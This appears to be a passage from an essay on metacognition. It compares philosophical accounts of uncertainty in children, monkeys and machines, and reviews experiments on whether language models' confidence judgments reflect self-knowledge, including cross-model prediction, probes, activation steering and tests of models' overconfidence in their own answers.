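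If Proust is right, children should be able to use their uncertainty before they can describe it, and she cites several studies that suggest they can. In one, children aged three and a half learned which object went with which animal and then took a memory test. Their stated confidence was no higher for pairs they remembered than for pairs they had forgotten. But they looked longer at the smiley faces that stood for high confidence when they had answered correctly. In another study, three-year-olds skipped trials adaptively, and their skill at this was unrelated to how well they understood other people's false beliefs. (One study did find that young children's skipping and spoken confidence followed parallel patterns, but the experimenters had first taught them to put feelings of uncertainty into words.)

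The weak relation that Nicholson and colleagues found between skipping and stated confidence also fits Proust's account, since she expects the two forms of metacognition to diverge. But she also holds that people use their concepts to interpret metacognitive feelings, so the two should still be somewhat related. A larger study with more skipped trials would be a better test.

Proust and Carruthers use the word "metacognition" differently, but both think that a monkey can skip trials adaptively without a thought such as "I am uncertain". They disagree about what the monkey monitors. On Carruthers's risk account, it estimates what will happen in the world if it presses a key, while Proust thinks it responds to features of its own processing. An experimenter could try to test this by slowing a monkey's decisions without making them less accurate. If the monkey then skipped more often, that would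 favor Proust's account.

Even so, it would not show that the monkey represents its own processing. The feeling of uncertainty might depend on that processing without representing it, and so only *concern* the monkey, in Perry's sense.

### Certainty about the world and confidence in a decision

In *Confidence and certainty*, Pouget, Drugowitsch and Kepecs (2016) define confidence as the probability that a decision or proposition is correct, given the evidence. They use "certainty" only for how the brain encodes probability distributions over other variables, such as the position or tilt of an object.

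Suppose a woman must judge whether a line tilts left or right. She knows nothing about the tilt beforehand, and her best estimate is 10 degrees to the right, with a bell-shaped spread of 5 degrees (one standard deviation). Her confidence in the answer "right" should be about 98%. If her estimate is only 2 degrees to the right with the same spread, she is equally certain about the tilt, but her confidence should be about 66%. If her estimate is 20 degrees to the right with a spread of 10, she is less certain about the tilt, but her confidence should again be about 98%.

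Confidence in this sense is about a decision, but the woman needs to know very little about herself to calculate it. Like the classifier's confidence in the answer "electron", it equals a probability about the world, in this case the probability that the line tilts to the right. A macaque could use the same number to estimate risk.

Fleming (2024) gives self-knowledge a larger role in *Metacognition and Confidence*, which focuses on people's confidence in their own decisions or actions, including hypothetical ones. In his account, this confidence draws on both a model of the world and a model of one's own cognitive system, and either may be wrong.

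Suppose the woman who saw a tilt of 10 degrees assumes that her eyesight has a spread of 5 degrees, when the true figure is 10. She will be 98% confident when she should be only about 84% confident. Her mistake comes from a false assumption about her own eyesight, and an eye test could reveal it. If the assumption works as part of a model of her own visual system, as Fleming proposes, then she represents something about herself, and facts about her can make that representation false, as the content reading requires.

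In the terms that Pouget and colleagues use, an ensemble's disagreement score concerns certainty about a variable, not confidence in a decision. In particle identification, the variable could be the probability that a particle with a given reading is an electron. If both members of a two-member ensemble put that probability at 50%, the score is zero, although the answer "electron" is no better than a coin toss. If one member instead gives 100% and the other 60%, the average is 80%, so "electron" is a much safer answer, but the score rises to 0.24 bits.

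The score also resembles the signs in Proust's account, since disagreement among the ensemble's members is rather like having several answers come to mind. If a machine used its score to decide which particles to pass to a physicist, it would be controlling its activity by monitoring its own processing. Proust might count this as a simple form of procedural metacognition, especially if the machine had learned from its successes and failures how much disagreement to tolerate. Carruthers could call it an estimate of risk. But neither account requires the score to represent the ensemble's knowledge. The kind of self-assessment Fleming describes would also require the machine to have a model of how reliable its ensemble is.

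## Experiments on whether a language model's confidence concerns itself

Researchers can measure a language model's confidence by asking it how sure it is or by reading the probabilities it gives to words such as "yes" and "no". This confidence is often higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but a system with no access to its own knowledge could achieve that by recognizing hard questions. Similarly, a teacher who has never met a pupil can predict that the pupil will know the capital of France but not the capital of Burkina Faso.

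The cross-model test compares how well a model predicts its own correctness with how well an equally able second model predicts it. If the first model's confidence draws on private access to its own knowledge, its predictions should be more accurate than the second model's. If its confidence depends only on how hard the questions are, the second model should do just as well.

A model's predictions of its own correctness are hard to compare fairly with another model's predictions of it. A stronger outside model may do better because it knows more of the answers. This matters most if it sees the answer it is judging, because it then only has to work out whether that answer is right. Hiding the answer makes the comparison fairer, but two models trained on much the same text will still have similar gaps in their knowledge. Each could use its own ignorance to predict the other's, so equal performance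 would not prove that neither has private access to information about itself.

### Two models predict each other

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Generalized Correctness Models*, using Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, two open models from 2024. They recorded which questions each model got right on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They trained each model on about 10,000 of these records to predict its own results and, separately, the other model's, then tested the predictions on about 3,500 further questions. In one version the predicting model was given only the question, and in the other it was also given the full response of the model whose results it was predicting.

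Given only the questions, Llama was 77.6% accurate at predicting whether its own answers would be right, and Qwen was 78.2% accurate at predicting whether Llama's would be. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. However, these percentages are weak evidence because Llama gets about 78% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting "right" would have been equally accurate.

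AUROC is a more informative measure, which is the chance that the predictor gives a higher score to a question the target got right than to one it got wrong, when both are chosen at random. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Predictor and target | Question only | Question and response |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen predicts Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama predicts Qwen | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen predicts Llama | 0.753 | 0.875 |
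| Llama predicts Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |

Averaging over the two models largely cancels their difference in ability, because each predicts once for itself and once for the other. When the models are given only the question, the average AUROC is 0.755 for self-prediction and 0.743 for predicting the other model. Self-prediction also scores higher in two pairs of smaller models, by 0.009 and 0.005. But one pairing appears twice in the results, with AUROCs of 0.719 and 0.730, so gaps of this size may be noise.

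When the predictors could see the responses, self-prediction was worse, at 0.813 against 0.830. This makes sense if the predictor is mostly checking the answer. A model that has learned something false will probably judge the same falsehood correct when it checks its own answer, while another model may detect the error. A test on five smaller models without special training gave a similar result. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for all five, and it did worst on its own answers.

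If two models fail on many of the same questions, that could hide some self-knowledge, but probably not much. Suppose two models can each answer 800 of 1,000 questions, including some that only one of them can answer, and there are 100 such questions in total. Each model has a private signal that is right three times out of four about whether it can answer a question. Using this signal to predict its own success gives an AUROC of 0.75, similar to the real figures. Using it to predict the other model's success gives about 0.67. The real models' AUROC fell by only about 0.01, so most of the information they used must have been something an outsider could use too.

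Xiao and colleagues also trained a single predictor, built from Qwen3-8B, on the records of eight models including Qwen3-8B itself. Its AUROC for Qwen3-8B's results was 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a version trained only on Qwen3-8B's own record. The shared predictor had about eight times as many training records, but most were about other models. A version that saw only the question, the chosen option and the name of the model that answered had an AUROC of 0.852. Removing the name lowered this to 0.847, so information about which model had answered made little difference.

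When the names are included, this predictor is like the dispatcher program that has to distinguish two ensembles. It has learned something about each named model, so it arguably represents the eight models, at least by label. One of them is the model it was built from, but the training treated that name like the others. A network can apparently represent a model's reliability from public records alone, even when the network was built from that model.

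### Earlier evidence for self-knowledge

Much of this research builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), which used two measures that later researchers have widely adopted. P(True) is the probability a model gives to a proposed answer being true, and P(IK), for "I know", is its estimate, before answering, of whether it knows the answer. The paper found that models could predict their own correctness better than chance. However, a predictor with no information about the model could also beat chance by judging how hard each question is.

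In *Looking inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict features of their own responses to hypothetical prompts. In a cross-model test, a model predicted these features better than a different model trained on records of the first one's behavior. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), adopts Binder and colleagues' definition of introspection as access to knowledge that comes from internal states and that outside observers can't obtain. The survey also reports that models struggled with hard or unfamiliar tasks.

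This result is compatible with the near-tie between Qwen and Llama, because the models in the two experiments were predicting different things. Which answer a model will give is a fact about the model, but whether that answer is right also depends on the world. A model could therefore have private access to its own inclinations without having information about which of them lead to mistakes.

Later findings are mixed. Liu and colleagues describe experiments in which models could sometimes anticipate their own answers and use this in a game, without having to report their confidence. They also describe a study of models' knowledge of language that reached a negative conclusion. Results may depend on the model's generation, too. In one study they cite, GPT-5 was about as good as people at explaining how it had weighed different factors in a decision, an ability the older GPT-4o lacked.

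### Famous subjects and known facts

An outsider could also use a subject's fame to guess whether a model knows a fact about it. People write more about famous people and places, so a model is more likely to have learned facts about them. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, tried to separate fame from knowledge of the particular fact.

The study used 200 questions, half about subjects with very many Wikipedia page views and half about subjects with very few. Eight models saw a document containing a wrong answer, reasoned step by step, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and then answered. Two of the eight were versions of others with the reasoning feature switched off. For most of the questions and models, Jeripity Venkata also knew whether the model had answered correctly before seeing the document.

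Across all the questions, confidence rose with the subject's fame (a correlation of 0.305). This came entirely from the difference between the famous and obscure halves, which models tended to rate 5 and 3 respectively. Among the obscure subjects, confidence didn't vary with fame (−0.005), but it was slightly higher when the model had known the fact beforehand (0.134).

This pattern gives the tracking reading some support, because a model that only recognized famous names could not produce it. But the effect is tiny, accounting for about 2% of the variation in confidence. Choosing the 100 least-viewed subjects also reduces the variation in fame, which tends to push its correlation toward zero. Some obscure facts are easy for any model to guess, such as the birthplace of someone with a distinctively Japanese name, and an outsider might have been more confident about those too. The study is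 also a single-author preprint whose reference list credits several works to "Others", so it deserves less weight than the rest of this evidence.

### Accuracy and consistency

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, asked what models learn when researchers train them to predict their own accuracy. They gave ten open models multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic, and measured a model's accuracy on each question as the probability it gave to the correct option. They then added LoRA adapters and a *probe*, a simple formula that turns the network's internal activity into a single number, and trained both to predict this accuracy before the model answered. The test questions came from different categories than the training questions.

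Before this training, the models' verbal estimates of their own accuracy had almost no correlation with their actual accuracy (0.04 on average). After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73. The difference can't be attributed to training alone, because the first figure comes from verbal estimates and the second from a probe. An untrained probe would not have been a useful baseline, because it gives arbitrary numbers.

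The probe could reach 0.73 in more than one way. Yax and colleagues compared its output with the *consistency* of the model's answers, which measures how concentrated the model's probability is on one option, whether or not that option is right. With M options, consistency is 1 − H / log M, where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and each of the others 1%. Its consistency is 0.88, but its accuracy is 0.97 if the favored option is right and 0.01 if another option is.

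A model's consistency depends only on the model, and researchers can calculate it without knowing the right answer. Accuracy also depends on the world. For example, when someone new takes over an office, the model's accuracy on a question about who holds it can change, but its consistency stays the same because the model has not changed.

On the medical questions, the trained confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Its confidence was much too high on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

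Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the test questions resembled the training data. The arithmetic test questions were very similar to the training questions, while the medical ones came from separate fields such as ophthalmology. When the team tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, confidence again followed consistency. Across 38,581 test questions, the less a question resembled the training data, the more closely confidence generally matched consistency and the less closely it matched accuracy.

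The researchers call tracking accuracy a form of third-person metacognition, because an outside observer could also learn which topics a model is good at from its past results. They call tracking consistency first-person, because it relies on a property of the model's own state that is available for any question. The probe still tracked consistency when they attached it halfway through the network, so it was not simply copying the final probabilities. At that point in the network, it largely stopped tracking accuracy.

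The consistency result is good evidence that the trained confidence varies with something in the model, even on unfamiliar topics. But it varies with how consistently the model answers, and a model can consistently give a false answer. It would also help to know how well a second model could predict the first one's consistency, since questions that get varied answers from one model probably get varied answers from another.

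The confidence can track consistency without representing it. A tourist who chooses restaurants by the length of the queue is still forming an opinion about the food. Training rewarded the probe for matching accuracy, so on a teleosemantic theory its output more plausibly represents accuracy, and consistency is only a means of estimating it.

Even so, a prediction of the model's accuracy is partly about the model, whereas the particle classifier's confidence in "electron" was equivalent to a claim about the particle. The model has not answered yet, so "this model will probably get it right" cannot be restated as a claim about the world alone. If someone retrained the model to give wrong answers, that prediction would become false even though the facts of medicine stayed the same.

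This is closer to the content reading than anything in the ensemble literature, but Perry's distinction still applies. Each probe had only one model's results to predict, so it did not need to represent which model they belonged to. "Self-knowledge" is also an odd name for the probe's output, because the adapters used in the prediction leave the network unable to answer the questions. The prediction therefore comes from an altered copy of the model and concerns the original.

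### Whether confidence affects behavior

A confidence measure that researchers extract from a model may not affect what the model does. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does by giving models an option to skip, much like the one in the monkey experiments.

GPT-4o first answered 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions with no option to skip. The researchers measured its confidence as the probability it gave the option it chose, rescaled so that such probabilities matched its success rate on a separate set of questions. They then asked the questions again with a fifth option for cases where no answer was clearly correct. GPT-4o skipped 57% of them. It got 69.1% of the rest right, compared with 63.7% of all the questions in the first round.

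GPT-4o's confidence in the first round helped predict which questions it would skip in the second. Confidence had about ten times the effect of the questions' difficulty or wording, but left most of the variation unexplained. Difficulty was measured as GPT-4o's own success rate over 20 attempts, with the options in different orders. The comparison therefore can't show whether GPT-4o was responding to its own particular gaps or to questions that most models find hard.

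To test whether confidence affects how often a model skips questions, Kumaran and colleagues changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model. They averaged its activity separately over 25 high-confidence questions and 25 low-confidence questions, and took the difference between the two averages. They then added this difference to the model's activity on new questions, or subtracted it, a technique called activation steering. Gemma skipped 28.2% of questions without steering, 7.0% with the strongest steering toward high confidence, and 66.5% with the strongest steering toward low confidence.

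The steering clearly changed something that controls skipping, but it may not have been purely confidence. Kumaran and colleagues defined high confidence as a large gap between the probabilities of the best answer and the skip option. Part of what they added or subtracted could therefore be a tendency to choose option five, the skip option. In a further analysis, they attributed 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from the skip option toward the real answers. But Gemma always chose its most probable option, so this shift is nearly the same as skipping less and is hard to count as a separate cause.

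In another test, the researchers told GPT-4o to skip a question whenever its confidence was below a stated level. It skipped more often as they raised the level, but far more often than the instruction required. According to the fitted curve, when its confidence was 80%, it would skip half the time even if the stated level was only 46%.

The models' verbal ratings give the best hint of self-assessment. After the first round, the researchers showed each of four models its own answer and asked how likely it was to be correct, on a scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4 with the confidence from the probabilities, and they were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Yet in all four models, combining the ratings with the probabilities predicted skipping better than the probabilities alone. Gemma's internal activity just before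 it answered explained 39% of the variation in its verbal ratings and 58% of the variation in the confidence from its probabilities.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the models combine two signals, one from the process that produces the answer and one that evaluates it. They acknowledge that the pattern alone doesn't establish that the second signal is second-order. They also found no sign that the models used privileged access to which answers were correct in deciding when to skip.

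A causal role matters to the content reading because, on some theories, a signal has content only if another part of the system uses it. But Carruthers's account of the monkeys also fits these results. The signal could represent "one of these options is very probably right", and the model could skip when it is weak. Steering would then have the same effect. Similarly, warming a thermostat's sensor by hand can switch off the boiler, which shows that the sensor controls the boiler but not that its signal is about the thermostat.

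### The same answer from the model and from the user

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested whether language models rate their own answers differently from anyone else's. They showed a model a question with an answer and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message.

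On MMLU, six open models were more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own than when it appeared to come from the user. The average gap ranged from 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers asked the models for their confidence. GPT-5.2 showed the same tendency, with gaps of 8 to 22 points. The open models' confidence was also generally better calibrated when the answer appeared to come from the user.

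In these MMLU tests, the model's "own" answer means only an answer presented as its reply. The researchers presented all four options this way in turn, including the ones the model would not have chosen. The question's wording also differed slightly, with one version asking about "your answer" and the other about "the answer".

The extra confidence may be partly justified. If a model picks the right option 70% of the time, its choice of option B is good evidence for B. If researchers tell it on four separate occasions that it picked A, then B, then C, then D, it could sensibly give each option 70%, for a total of 280%. The actual totals ranged from about 198% to 315%. However, the totals were also above 100% when the answers came from the user, at about 135% to 243%, so the model's trust in its own choices can't fully explain the extra confidence.

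These results count against a simple version of the tracking reading for confidence that models state on request. The stated confidence changed a great deal even though the model's knowledge of the subject was the same in both cases. It may partly depend on that knowledge, but it also depends on who appears to have written the answer.

To respond in this way, a model has to distinguish its own messages from the user's. The transcript shows who wrote each message, so this ability need not support the content reading. Similarly, a pupil may trust an answer more if it seems to be in her own handwriting than if it seems to be in a classmate's, even if somebody forged it. Her belief that she wrote the forged answer is false and partly about herself, but her confidence in the answer is still about the answer.

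### Reports that only facts about the model could contradict

Some experiments that don't study confidence come closer to what the content reading requires. Liu and colleagues describe tests in which researchers insert a concept into a model's internal activity and ask the model whether it can detect one. If the model reports a concept when none was inserted, its report is false regardless of the state of the outside world. Models can detect inserted concepts in some settings, but the ability is fragile.

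In related tests, researchers label texts according to a model's internal activity, show the model some labeled examples and ask it to label new texts. Both large and small models often do better than chance, though only for a limited part of their activity. A comparison with another model matters here too, because that model might be able to guess the labels from the text alone.

Researchers could adapt these ideas to confidence by teaching two copies of one model different sets of invented facts, then asking each copy to predict which questions it and the other copy would get right. The copies would have the same abilities and the same other gaps, and nothing else they had learned would help with the invented facts. If each copy predicted its own results better than the other's, that would be strong evidence for the tracking reading. To also test the content reading, researchers could steer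 one copy to answer more consistently without changing which answers it favors. The copy might report that something about itself had changed, or it might only become surer of the invented facts.
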